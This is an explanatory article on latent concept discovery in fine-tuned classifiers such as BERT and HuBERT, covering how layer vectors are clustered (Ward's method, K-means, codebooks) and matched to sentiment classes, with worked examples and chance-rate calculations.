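# Concept discovery in fine-tuned classifiers: how final layers become task-specific and align with output classes

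## What are latent concepts, and what does fine-tuning do to a network?

A text classifier sorts passages into a fixed set of classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or toxic and harmless posts. Since about 2018, engineers have mostly built these classifiers in two stages. They first train a large neural network on a lot of unlabelled text (pre-training), then train it further on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled for the task (fine-tuning). Engineers build speech classifiers the same way, using recordings instead of text.

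Concept discovery is a way to study how fine-tuning changes the inside of a network. A researcher takes the vectors the network computes for words, uses an algorithm to group nearby vectors, and looks at what the members of each group have in common. The shared trait is usually linguistic in a pre-trained network, such as a word ending or a kind of name, but in the last layers of a fine-tuned network it is often just the class label.

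### One sentence through BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the text network that much of the direct evidence comes from. How the network works is easiest to see with an example sentence. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) uses this line about a film as an example of praise: "Roger Dodger is one of the most compelling variations on this theme."

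BERT works on tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces ("flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less"). A classification token, CLS, goes before the first word, and a separator goes after the last. If no word is split, the Roger Dodger sentence comes to fifteen tokens, counting the full stop.

Each token enters the network as a vector, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one that marks which sentence it belongs to when the input is a pair. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original sizes, has twelve layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, using an operation called attention to mix in information from all the other tokens, both before and after it. A representation is one of these vectors, 768 numbers for one token at one layer. The sentence's fifteen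 tokens yield 180 representations across the twelve layers, plus the fifteen input vectors, which many studies count as a separate layer.

Socher and colleagues also give the sentence with "least" in place of "most". "Compelling" is in the same position in both versions, so its input vector is the same. From the first layer on, its vectors in the two versions can differ, because one draws on "most" and the other on "least". For this reason, researchers call these representations contextual, and the same word can end up in several groups.

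The verdict comes from the CLS token. Its vector after the last layer, C, serves as the summary of the whole input, and a small output layer, the classification head, turns it into one score per class. The head is a table of weights W with one row of 768 numbers for each class, so a two-way sentiment head has 1,536 weights. Each score is the product of C with one row, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

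p(class k) = exp(C·W_k) / Σ_j exp(C·W_j)

If the scores happened to be 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the probabilities would be about 95% and 5%.

### Which weights change

Pre-training needs no human labels because the answers come from the text. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. For example, the network should fill the blank in "my dog is ___" with "hairy". They usually replaced the chosen token with a mask symbol, but one time in ten they used a random word and one time in ten they kept the original, because mask symbols don't appear when people later use the network. In a second exercise, the network received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in its source. The training text contained 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and training took four days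 on sixteen of Google's specialised chips.

The second pre-training exercise uses the CLS vector, C, but Devlin and colleagues warn that C is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned.

To fine-tune the network, an engineer attaches a new head and continues training on labelled sentences. After each small batch, the training procedure compares the predicted probabilities with the labels and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct class. Only the head's 1,536 weights are new, but the procedure also adjusts all the others, about 110 million of them. Devlin and colleagues needed only three passes over the data, which took at most an hour on a single cloud processor.

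Fine-tuning here updates all twelve layers as well as the head. If it had trained only the head, every word vector would be the same as after pre-training, and concept discovery would find no change.

### HuBERT, the speech counterpart

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to audio. Seven convolutional layers, each computing its output from a short sliding window, turn a recording into one vector, called a frame, for every 20 milliseconds. A four-second sentence gives about 200 frames. These then pass through BERT-style layers, twelve in the base model and twenty-four in the large one.

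Predicting hidden sounds is harder to set up than predicting hidden words, because speech has no ready vocabulary of units and no marked boundaries between them. Hsu and colleagues made a vocabulary by sorting frames into 100 groups using simple acoustic measurements. They then hid stretches of ten frames and trained the network to predict the group number of each hidden frame. They repeated the process with 500 groups, this time sorting the frames by the first network's sixth-layer vectors. These groups are sound units used as training targets. They differ from the latent concepts that researchers later look for in the finished network, although clustering produces both.

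When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned HuBERT to transcribe speech, they added a new output layer, froze the convolutional layers, and updated everything else. A sentiment classifier makes one prediction per recording, and HuBERT has no CLS token, so developers usually average the frame vectors before passing them to the classification head. For concept discovery, researchers average the frame vectors within each spoken word instead, so that speech and text models both produce word vectors.

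### Groups that nobody asked for

A latent concept is a group of representations that an algorithm finds close together in one layer. People interpret it by listing the words it contains. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) loosely defines a concept as a meaningful group of words, where "meaningful" means that some linguistic relation, shallow or deep, connects them. The groups found in pre-trained BERT include superlatives ending in "-est", places in Germany, and years from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They also include two groups of similar-looking decimal numbers, one of percentages and the other of sums of money.

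In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) show a group of nouns ending in "y" from BERT, and groups of words that come from positive reviews in models fine-tuned on film reviews. They also compare such groups with predefined categories, such as months of the year. A latent concept matches that category if nearly all its members are occurrences of "January", "February" and so on. Speech models also produce groups based on sound that spelling would not suggest. In *From Words to Waves*, Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues found a group of names in HuBERT that begin with the sound of an English "j".

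An older and still common way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's representations to predict a property chosen in advance, such as part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from the representations. Probes work for any property with labelled data, but they can't reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. A probe with enough capacity and data can also detect a faint trace of a property that has almost no effect on how the vectors are arranged, so its success is weak evidence about the structure of the representations.

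Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, set out this problem and also the opposite one. Plain clustering imposes no categories, but it gives the researcher little control and tends to return whatever is most prominent, often just word identity or word sense. Their own method sits between the two. They trained a probe on a yes-or-no question, for instance whether a phrase names an entity, and made it answer by way of 32 unnamed subclasses:

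P(yes | x) = S / (1 + S), where S = Σ_i exp(w_i·x)

Here x is the representation and each w_i belongs to one subclass. The training labels are only "yes" or "no". They don't distinguish people, dates and organisations among the entities, so any such division has to come from the arrangement of the vectors. Without further constraints, the probe can put everything into one subclass, so Michael and colleagues added two penalties, one for using few subclasses overall and one for spreading a single example over many.

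The subclasses matched some familiar categories better than others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, those from BERT recovered dates at 0.70 and persons at 0.48, while those from ELMo, a slightly older network, recovered dates at 0.38 and persons at 0.81. Languages and laws scored close to zero in both. Some divisions matched no existing scheme. For example, both networks separated small numbers, up to about seven, from large ones. Michael and colleagues describe their test as high in specificity and low in power, which means that finding a known category is strong evidence that it is prominent in the representations, but the test may miss categories that are there.

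Dalvi and colleagues objected that the remaining supervision, the yes-or-no task, influences which concepts come out. Their method, latent concept analysis, drops that task and clusters the raw representations of words from news text. Most of the work on fine-tuned classifiers uses this method. Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 groups from BERT's last layer and judged 243, or 87%, to be meaningful. Their agreement was decent but not perfect (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance). People readily see a common thread in a list of words, so 87% is probably an overestimate.

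The better argument for the method is that ready-made schemes fit the groups badly. Parts of speech matched more of the 1,000 groups than any other scheme the team tried, but still only 30%. Few researchers would have thought to probe for some of the remaining groups, and not all of these were welcome. One put "Moms" and "Granny" together with "housekeeper" and "Nanny".

Clustering a fine-tuned classifier's vectors is unsupervised only in the sense that the clustering algorithm doesn't use the class labels. Fine-tuning has already moved the vectors according to those labels. A cluster that contains only praise therefore shows that those vectors lie close together, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the concept of praise without labels.

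### SST-2 and the central observation

Most of these studies use SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. To build the treebank, Socher and colleagues took 11,855 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, split them by grammar into 215,154 phrases, and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and keeps the 9,613 that are positive or negative.

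SST-2, the version that people now fine-tune on, is larger. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included it in *GLUE*, a standard suite of language tasks, and list 67,000 training items. They describe the labels as sentence-level, but the treebank does not have that many sentences, so most of the items must be phrases. For example, the sample entry in Hugging Face's copy, *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, is "hide new secretions from the parental units", labelled negative. So when a study counts a word as coming from a positive or a negative input, the input may be a fragment of a few words. For speech, Ersoy and colleagues had a voice synthesiser read SST-2 aloud. The recordings are available in the Qatar Computing Research Institute's *MultimodalXplain* collection, along with the team's fine-tuned BERT and HuBERT.

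In pre-trained BERT, Durrani and colleagues found only groups that mix words from positive and negative SST-2 reviews. After fine-tuning, groups in the final layers lean toward one class. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 78% of last-layer groups in BERT contain a single sentiment class, compared with 95% in RoBERTa and 94% in XLM-R (two later relatives of BERT), and 67% in Llama2-chat, a conversational model. In 2025, Ersoy and colleagues reported that one-class groups also emerge in the final layers of a fine-tuned HuBERT.

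The classifier's predictions may not depend on these groups. In BERT, the classification head receives only the CLS vector from the last layer, so the last-layer vectors of ordinary words never affect the output. A group of these vectors could consist entirely of words of praise and still contribute nothing to the prediction. Word vectors one layer down can contribute, because the last layer's CLS vector draws on them through attention. Only an experiment can show whether they do so through the groups that a clustering algorithm finds.

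The groups don't establish that the network reasons about sentiment, although Ersoy and colleagues interpret the change in BERT's upper layers as a shift towards "task-specific reasoning". SST-2 is a lenient test of reasoning. In 2013 Socher and colleagues tested a classifier that only tallies words and word pairs, and it got 83% of whole sentences right. When they negated 21 positive sentences, for example by changing "most compelling" to "least compelling", it changed its classification of only four. BERT-base reaches 93.5% on SST-2, so it does more than tally, at least some of the time. But for most sentences, a last-layer group of favourable reviews would look the same whether the network had computed the effect of "least" on "compelling" or had only added up the pleasant words.

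## How are latent concepts extracted from a layer?

Latent concept analysis, a 2022 method by Dalvi and colleagues, turns a dataset into vectors, removes some of them and clusters the rest. People then read the resulting clusters, which are the latent concepts. Several choices in this procedure affect which concepts a researcher can find.

### Collecting the vectors

For pre-trained BERT, Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 random sentences, about five million words, from a corpus of 2018 news. To see what fine-tuning does, Durrani and colleagues ran sentences from the classifier's own training data through both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Because the text is the same, any difference between the two sets of groups comes from the weights.

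The researcher stores a vector for each occurrence of a word at every layer and processes each layer separately. When BERT splits a word into pieces, the researcher averages their vectors. If "compelling" occurs 30 times in the data, each layer has 30 vectors for it, each with 768 numbers. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* also includes each sentence's CLS vector, treating it as another word. A group can then contain word vectors, sentence vectors or both, which helps because the classification head uses only the CLS vector.

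Five million rows are too many for the usual clustering algorithm, so Dalvi and colleagues cut them to about 210,000 by dropping words that occur only once or more than ten times, and function words such as "the" and "of". Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, instead drop words that occur fewer than five times and keep 20 random occurrences of each remaining word.

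Filtering words by frequency can cause the method to miss concepts. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, removed words with fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 occurrences from the data they ran through Llama-2, a general language model. This halved the data, and the share of part-of-speech tags that at least one group matched fell from 56% to 29%. For sentiment, the words at risk of removal include "not", "most" and "least". Under the 2022 filter, they would not appear in any group, although the network still processes them and they still influence the vectors of the words around them.

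### Ward's method, on five points

The standard algorithm is agglomerative clustering. It starts with each row as its own group and merges two groups at each step until K groups remain.

Ward's criterion decides which pair to merge. It measures the spread of a group as the sum of squared distances from each member to the group's centre, which is the average of its members. The algorithm picks the merge that adds least to the total spread. For groups A and B, with n_A and n_B members and centres μ_A and μ_B, the rise is

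Δ(A, B) = [n_A · n_B / (n_A + n_B)] × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

Take five points on a line, at 0, 4, 6, 9 and 10, and merge until two groups remain:

| Merge | Rise in spread | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 with 10 | ½ × 1² = 0.5 | {0} {4} {6} {9, 10} |
| 4 with 6 | ½ × 2² = 2 | {0} {4, 6} {9, 10} |
| 0 with {4, 6} | ⅔ × 5² ≈ 16.7 | {0, 4, 6} {9, 10} |

Before the last merge, the centre of {4, 6} is 4.5 away from the centre of {9, 10} and 5 away from the point at 0. The algorithm still merges {4, 6} with 0, because it compares squared distances multiplied by a weight that depends on group size. The weight is 1 for joining two pairs, which gives 20.25, and ⅔ for joining a pair with a single point, which gives about 16.7. The weight grows with group size and reaches 50 for two groups of 100 members each, so large groups stay apart unless their centres are very close, while stray points are easily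 absorbed.

The merges form a tree, which helps people interpret the groups. Dalvi and colleagues showed annotators the words in each group and the sentences they came from. The annotators judged whether the group was meaningful, labeled it, and judged whether it still made sense when combined with its sibling, the group it would merge with next. Of the 187 groups, 142 still made sense when combined. For example, percentages and sums of money are siblings in BERT's last layer, and together they form a group of decimal numbers. The annotators covered only the last layer because reading the groups is slow.

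### K-means, and why its groups can differ

K-means reduces the same total spread as Ward's method, but it can move points between clusters, whereas Ward's method never undoes a merge. It starts from K guessed centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

With initial guesses for the centres at 0 and 10, K-means groups the five points into {0, 4} and {6, 9, 10}, with a total spread of about 16.7. That is better than the 19.2 from Ward's method, which joined 4 and 6 early and kept them together. But with guesses at 4 and 9, K-means stops at Ward's grouping, {0, 4, 6} and {9, 10}, because no single point is then nearer to the other centre. Since the result depends on the initial guesses, people run K-means several times and keep the best result. Hawasly and colleagues used ten starts.

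It's hard to say whether K-means or Ward's method groups real vectors better, because there is no correct grouping to compare them with. As a substitute, Hawasly and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label each word's part of speech, expecting the last layer to arrange words by those labels. They then counted the groups in which at least 95% of the words had the same label. On the same 245,000 words, 60% of the K-means groups met this threshold, compared with 48% of Ward's. The gap was much smaller for a set of finer grammatical labels (71% and 67%). Ward's method produced more small groups but also a longer tail of very large ones. Its median group had 275 words, compared with 319 for K-means.

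By contrast, *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found that bottom-up methods were better than K-means at sorting stretches of unlabelled speech into a vocabulary, in all three languages tested. It reports that K-means tends to make groups of similar size, which suits language badly because a few words are very common and most are rare. The two results probably differ because a part of speech includes many different words, so medium-sized groups fit it well, while a vocabulary needs one group per word, with very uneven sizes. A sentiment class is more like a part of speech in this respect, so I would expect K-means to do reasonably well there, though neither comparison tests this.

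Neither comparison shows what shape the groups have. K-means produces compact groups because it assigns each point to the nearest centre. Dalvi and colleagues tried to assign new words to Ward's groups in the same way, but this failed because the groups were irregular and far from round. They instead trained a separate classifier, which reached a precision of 75% on words it had not seen.

### How many groups?

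Both methods require choosing the number of groups, K, in advance. Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000, and Durrani and colleagues used 600, a value later studies often copy. K is unrelated to the number of output classes. For example, each of a sentiment classifier's two classes can contain hundreds of groups.

Two textbook methods for choosing K gave no reliable answer. The elbow method plots the total spread against K and looks for the bend after which extra groups stop helping. For Durrani and colleagues it led to so many groups that a lot of them had fewer than five words. The silhouette method scores each point by comparing a, its average distance to the rest of its own group, with b, its average distance to the nearest other group:

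s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

When Ward's method clusters the five-point example, the point at 6 has a = 4 and b = 3.5, so its silhouette score is −0.125. The score is negative because the point is closer, on average, to the other group. Durrani and colleagues got the best silhouette score at K = 10, which is far too coarse to separate months from place names. They tried several values and chose 600 to avoid too many tiny groups or huge ones, though they say it may not be the best choice. They found the same main patterns at 600 and 1,000, and in trial runs on BERT with K from 200 to 1,000.

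The number of groups, K, affects how many groups look pure, meaning that all their words come from one class. It doesn't change the vectors or the tree that Ward's method builds, so going from 1,000 groups to 600 only takes 400 more merges. Raising K splits groups. If all the words in a group come from positive reviews, splitting it gives two pure groups, and splitting a mixed group sometimes gives a pure one as well. The number of pure groups therefore never falls as K rises, and when every vector is its own group, all of them are pure.

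Small groups can also contain words from only one class by chance. With two equally common classes, five unrelated words all come from the same class about 6% of the time. Durrani and colleagues point out a similar problem with grammar, where a group containing only "bad" and "worse" counts as a perfect match for adjectives. The percentage of one-class groups therefore depends partly on K, so percentages from studies with different K are not directly comparable. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is much safer, as long as both use the same K and the same sentences.

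### The memory problem

Ward's method needs the distance between every pair of vectors, so doubling the number of vectors quadruples the memory. With 250,000 vectors there are about 31 billion pairs, and storing an eight-byte number for each takes 250 GB, while the vectors themselves take less than 1 GB. In practice the program needs more than that. Durrani and colleagues reported 400 GB for 250,000 vectors of size 768 in 2022.

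K-means compares each row only with K centres, so its memory use grows in proportion to the data. Hawasly and colleagues could run it on all 906,000 words of their part-of-speech data, and the share of matching groups in BERT's last layer rose from 60% to 68%. They also tried a compromise, the Leaders algorithm, which replaces nearby rows with their average and then applies Ward's method to the averages. It reached 62% but still needed over 400 GB of memory.

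More data also makes it practical to look at phrases. In a sentiment classifier, Hawasly and colleagues found many more phrases of two to five words in the groups made by K-means than in those made by Ward's method. Phrases are useful for sentiment because one like "least compelling" means something that neither word means alone.

### Learning the groups with a codebook

Yu and colleagues saved memory in a different way. Their method, VQLC, uses vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. The list is called a codebook, and VQLC's has 400 entries, called codes. The classifier's weights stay frozen.

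An encoder, a small network, first maps each word's vector h to a new vector z of the same size. It adds a modest non-linear correction to a linear map, so that z keeps much of the original arrangement. The algorithm then finds the code e nearest to z, by squared distance, and passes e on in place of z. A decoder, another small network, tries to rebuild h from e alone. Since only 400 different codes can reach the decoder, it can do well only if words that share a code had similar vectors in the first place. Training minimises

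loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 × ‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the decoder's attempt at h. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second keeps the encoder's outputs close to their codes.

The algorithm updates each code using a running average of the vectors assigned to it. For each code, it keeps a count of these vectors and their sum. After every batch, it multiplies both by 0.99, adds 0.01 times the batch's count and sum, and sets the code to the sum divided by the count. Suppose a code is at 5 on a line, with a running count of 10 and a sum of 50. The next batch adds 20 vectors that average 8. The count becomes 10.1, the sum becomes 51.1, and the code moves to about 5.06. These small steps keep one unusual batch from changing the codebook too much. If a code receives no vectors for 100 batches, the algorithm can move it to a vector that the current codes fit badly.

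After training, each concept consists of the words that share a code and the average of their encoded vectors. New words go to the nearest code. In a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to sort news by topic, one concept covers Olympic swimming and athletics ("Phelps", "freestyle", "200-meter") and another covers reports of baseball games, although both fall in the sports class.

The cost figures come from different machines and datasets, so they are best compared within each study:

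| Study | Method | Word vectors | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawasly and colleagues | Ward | 245,000 | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
| Hawasly and colleagues | K-means | 906,000 | 14 GB | 9 hours |
| Yu and colleagues | Ward | 200,000 | 229 GB | 3.5 hours for the first 100,000 |
| Yu and colleagues | K-means | 500,000 | 17.5 GB | 7 minutes |
| Yu and colleagues | VQLC | 500,000 | 2.5 GB | 9 minutes |

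The 3.5-hour figure comes from a separate run on 100,000 vectors. Yu and colleagues measured graphics-card memory for K-means and VQLC but ordinary memory for Ward's method, though a ninetyfold gap is too large to be explained by that difference. VQLC's advantage over K-means is less clear. Its memory use stays almost constant because it processes the data in small batches, but K-means also has a version that does this, and Yu and colleagues did not include it as a baseline.

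The groups also seem readable. Yu and colleagues asked three language models to rank the concepts from each method by how well they explained a prediction, and VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. A later section covers a separate test, which measures how much predictions change when a concept is removed. Unlike older methods such as Ward's, which group vectors that are close together in the layer itself, VQLC groups vectors that are close together after the encoder has adjusted them.

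### Codes that connect two layers

Each layer in a network like BERT adds its result to the vector it receives, so much of what one layer contains remains in the next. Clustering each layer separately can therefore find the same concept repeatedly. To address this, *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a codebook to connect two layers. The codebook receives the vectors from a lower layer, such as layer 8 of BERT, and a decoder must produce those of a higher layer, such as layer 12.

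The quantiser also works a little differently during training. It picks at random among the five nearest codes, with probabilities that fall off with squared distance d:

p(code j) = exp(−d_j) / Σ_i exp(−d_i)

If one code's squared distance is 1 larger than another's, it is about 2.7 times less likely to be picked. This randomness spreads the words over more codes. The codebook starts from K-means centres, which usually worked better than random ones.

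The decoder receives both the codes and the lower layer's unquantised vectors. Garg and colleagues intend this to keep low-level detail out of the codebook, but it also means that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the codes carry all the information that passes between the layers.

Their experiments also suggest that a few hundred groups are enough, at least for one film-review dataset. They measured how many codes a RoBERTa classifier effectively used, counting rarely used codes for less. It effectively used about 30 codes from a codebook of 50 and 139 from one of 400. Tripling the codebook to 1,200 raised that number only to 185.

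The code a word gets depends on its context. In the film reviews, "entertainment" gets one code in negative reviews and another in positive ones, and most of the other words at each code come from reviews of the same class. Garg and colleagues also tested whether people could interpret the groups. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds for 19 reviews, but not the reviews themselves, and guessed the classifier's predictions. They were right 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with hierarchical clustering, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and it suggests that a group from the standard method can be hard to interpret even when the algorithm has worked correctly.

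### Are concepts round, or straight?

K-means and both codebook methods represent a concept by a centre, while sparse autoencoders, discussed in a later section, represent it by a direction. Neither suits every shape that a concept's vectors can form. If the vectors for the twelve months formed a ring, for example, the ring's centre would not resemble any month, and K-means with a large K would split the ring into arcs.

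Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, tried a method that allows for curved groups. They took 100,000 token vectors per layer from general language models and compressed each to 50 numbers with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then grouped the vectors with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions of any shape. It doesn't need the number of groups, K, to be set in advance, but it does need a minimum group size, here 50 tokens. A token can belong partly to a group, and tokens outside the dense regions are left ungrouped as noise.

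Many tokens were noise. The median share of tokens that belonged to a group was 45%, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. Ward's method and K-means would have put all the noise tokens in groups. When a study reports that most groups in a late layer have some property, those groups may include many words that don't clearly belong in any group.

The evidence that concepts are curved is weaker. Specht and colleagues checked their groups by testing whether each layer most resembles the one next to it. Their measure correctly identified this 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% for a measure built on straight directions. The new measure also separated neighbouring layers from distant ones more sharply, so it is more sensitive, but that doesn't show that the groups have the right shape. UMAP can also distort distances between groups, and some of the gaps that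 HDBSCAN finds may come from the compression.

Specht and colleagues studied fine-tuning in a chat model, not a classifier. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with three later stages of its training into an assistant called Tulu 3. On a scale where 1 means identical grouping, the same layer scored above 0.8 between any two stages. The biggest change came with the first stage, which trains the model on example answers. Every comparison showed a sharp drop in similarity at the final layer, which they attribute to that layer specialising in predicting the next word. It is not yet known whether a classifier's last layers would yield curved groups, compact ones or mostly noise. The method's clustering step also limits it to about 100,000 tokens, fewer than Ward's method handled in 2022.

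## How is a latent concept matched to an output class?

Clustering at 600 groups per layer produces 7,800 groups across BERT's twelve layers and its input vectors, too many for anyone to read. To find the groups that line up with an output class, researchers use a counting rule called θ-alignment.

### The matching rule

Let C be a latent concept, which is a set of word occurrences, and let Z be a category such as "past-tense verb" or "positive". C matches Z if

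|C ∩ Z| / |C| ≥ θ

The top of the fraction is the number of members of C that fall in Z, and the bottom is the total number of members of C. The researcher picks the threshold θ. Durrani and colleagues used 95% and Ersoy and colleagues used 90%, so a group with 37 positive members out of 40 (92.5%) would match at the 90% threshold but not at 95%. Durrani and colleagues found the same patterns at higher and lower thresholds.

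Nearly all of a group must fall in a category for the two to match, but the group can be a tiny part of the category. A group of forty words can match the positive class even if positive reviews contain hundreds of thousands of other words. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) give an early version of the formula that divides by the size of the category instead of the size of the group. This is probably a mistake, because no group could then match a category as large as nouns, yet they report that up to a quarter of a network's groups matched a part of speech.

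Sajjad and colleagues compared groups from seven pre-trained networks with a long list of categories, including word endings, grammatical tags and dictionary classes. The share of groups that matched at least one category ranged from 44% in XLNet to 72% in XLM-R. A higher share doesn't mean a better network, since XLNet does better than BERT on the GLUE tasks but has a lower share of matches. XLM-R is multilingual and splits words into small pieces, and many of its matches were groups of words that only share a string of letters.

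### Alignment and coverage

Counting matched groups has an obvious weakness. If every group in a layer consisted of nouns, all of them would match a part of speech, although the layer would separate nothing else. Hawasly and colleagues therefore average two shares:

score = ½ × (matched groups / all groups + categories found / all categories)

They call the first share alignment and the second coverage. A category counts as found if at least one group matches it. Here is a small example with five groups of 20 words and four categories (noun, verb, adjective, adverb):

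| Group | Members | Match at θ = 95% | Match at θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 nouns | noun | noun |
| B | 19 nouns, 1 verb | noun | noun |
| C | 20 adjectives | adjective | adjective |
| D | 18 verbs, 2 nouns | none | verb |
| E | 10 adverbs, 10 adjectives | none | none |

At 95%, three of the five groups match (60%) and they cover two of the four categories (50%), so the score is 0.55. At 90%, group D also matches, and the score rises to 0.775. In Hawasly and colleagues' BERT model for parts of speech, 68% of the K-means groups matched a tag and together they covered 75.5% of the tags, for a score of 0.72. Alignment was almost the same for RoBERTa (about 57%) and XLM-R (about 56%), but RoBERTa covered 78% of the tags and XLM-R only 64%.

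The combined score is of little use for sentiment, which has only two categories, because one positive group and one negative group are enough for full coverage. If those were the only matches among 600 groups, alignment would be 0.3%, but the score would still be just over 0.5. Durrani et al. and Ersoy et al. avoid this problem by plotting the number of positive and negative groups in each layer.

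### How a word gets a sentence's label

In part-of-speech tagging every word has its own label, but in sentiment analysis each label applies to a whole input. The researcher therefore gives every word the label of its input. The Roger Dodger sentence is positive, so "compelling", "Dodger", "theme" and "the" all count as positive. In the version with "least", the same words all count as negative.

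Durrani and colleagues define the positive category as words that appear only in positive sentences. They count each occurrence of a word separately, with its own vector, so each "the" belongs to the category of the review it comes from, positive or negative.

A group can therefore match the positive class without containing any praise. A network that grouped words only by dictionary meaning might also produce a few groups that pass the threshold, because people mostly write words like "tedious" and "lifeless" in negative reviews.

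Durrani and colleagues call groups that match neither class "neutral", and *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* calls them "mixed". Neither name describes the sentiment of the words. At a threshold of 95%, for example, a group is neutral even if 94% of its words come from positive reviews.

### What would chance give?

Suppose 56% of the words in a dataset come from positive inputs, and that a clustering algorithm forms groups of 20 words at random. To reach 95%, at least 19 of the 20 must be positive:

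P = 0.56²⁰ + 20 × 0.56¹⁹ × 0.44 ≈ 0.00015

Among 600 such groups, the expected number of positive matches is 0.09. Lowering the threshold to 90% also counts groups with 18 positive words. This makes a match eight times as likely, but each group's probability of matching is still about 0.001. By this calculation, a handful of matching groups would be strong evidence that the layer sorts words by class.

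The calculation treats the words as independent draws, but all the words in a sentence share one label. Suppose the 20 words come from four sentences, five from each. A single negative sentence would bring the positive share down to 75%, so the group matches only if all four sentences are positive. The probability of that is 0.56⁴, or about 0.10, which is more than 600 times the earlier figure. Out of 600 groups, about 59 would match the positive class by chance.

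Real groups are larger, with medians of about 300 words in Hawasly and colleagues' data, but a larger group is less likely to match by chance only if its words come from many different inputs. A group of 300 words drawn equally from fifteen sentences would have about the same chance of matching as 20 independent words. SST-2 probably makes the problem worse, because a single occurrence of "compelling" in a review can appear in several overlapping phrases, often with the same label and nearly the same vector. CLS vectors are less prone to this problem because each input has only one.

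Unequal classes can produce as many chance matches as dependence between words can. If 90% of the words belong to one class, a group of 20 independent words reaches the 95% threshold for that class with probability 0.39. A toxicity dataset in which 90% of posts are harmless would therefore produce many "harmless" groups in any network.

### Why the base model is the right comparison

Calculating the true chance rate would require knowing how many sentences each group draws on, how much the items overlap and how strongly vocabulary correlates with the label. Comparing with the base model, on the same data and with the same K and θ, makes most of this unnecessary, because if overlap between items or words like "tedious" were enough to produce matches, the base model's groups should match too.

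In Durrani and colleagues' base models, every group was neutral in every layer, for both film reviews and hate speech. Ersoy and colleagues plot sentiment matches only for the fine-tuned networks, so their closest equivalent to a control is the early layers, which process the same words with the same labels.

Comparison with the base model does not rule out the possibility that fine-tuning pulls the words of each sentence closer together, so that groups draw on fewer sentences. Matches would then become more common even if class had no effect on the grouping. Keeping the fine-tuned groups, shuffling the labels among the inputs and counting again would test this directly, but Durrani and colleagues don't report doing so. The test would be unlikely to overturn the main result, because even if every group drew equally on just four sentences, only about 14% would match one class or the other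 by chance. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, which uses a 90% threshold, reports 78% for BERT's last layer. The test would be well worth doing for a layer where only a few dozen groups match.

### What a match leaves open

The calculation matches concepts to output classes using the dataset's labels, which differ from the network's predictions whenever the network makes a mistake. BERT-base misclassifies about 6.5% of SST-2 test sentences. On new text, a group of words that followed the network's predictions perfectly would therefore have, on average, about 6.5% of labels that disagree with those predictions, and would fail a 95% threshold.

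Durrani and colleagues largely avoid this problem by clustering the training data, where a network makes fewer mistakes, but the groups may then partly reflect memory of particular reviews. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* compares the groups with the network's predictions. For each input, it takes the last-layer vector that most influenced the prediction and looks up its group. In BERT, the group's class matched the prediction more than 99% of the time. This check also used training data, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for new reviews. Clustering unseen text and labelling each word with the network's prediction would address both problems.

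The number of matching groups also doesn't reflect their size. If a layer has nine pure groups of 50 words and one mixed group of 5,000, 90% of its groups match a class, but those groups hold only 8% of its words. Durrani and colleagues leave out groups with five or fewer different words, which removes trivial matches like the pair "bad" and "worse". This doesn't remove the group built from four sentences, since 20 words of running text nearly always include more than five different ones.

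A match doesn't reveal what the members have in common beyond the label. A positive group might hold adjectives of praise, names of admired actors, or words from reviews of one popular film. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* gives an example in which RoBERTa and XLM-R, fine-tuned on identical data, both gave the correct answer for the same input. The group behind RoBERTa's answer was small and consisted mostly of units of measurement, while XLM-R's was large and varied, with many words from finance and economics.

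### Asking a language model for a name

Ready-made categories describe only some groups, so someone has to look at the members of the rest to find out what they share. Dalvi and colleagues sorted the groups that matched none of their categories into three kinds: mixtures of known categories, such as singular and plural nouns for food and plants; groups with a clear theme that no category scheme included, such as compound words; and groups that made no sense to them.

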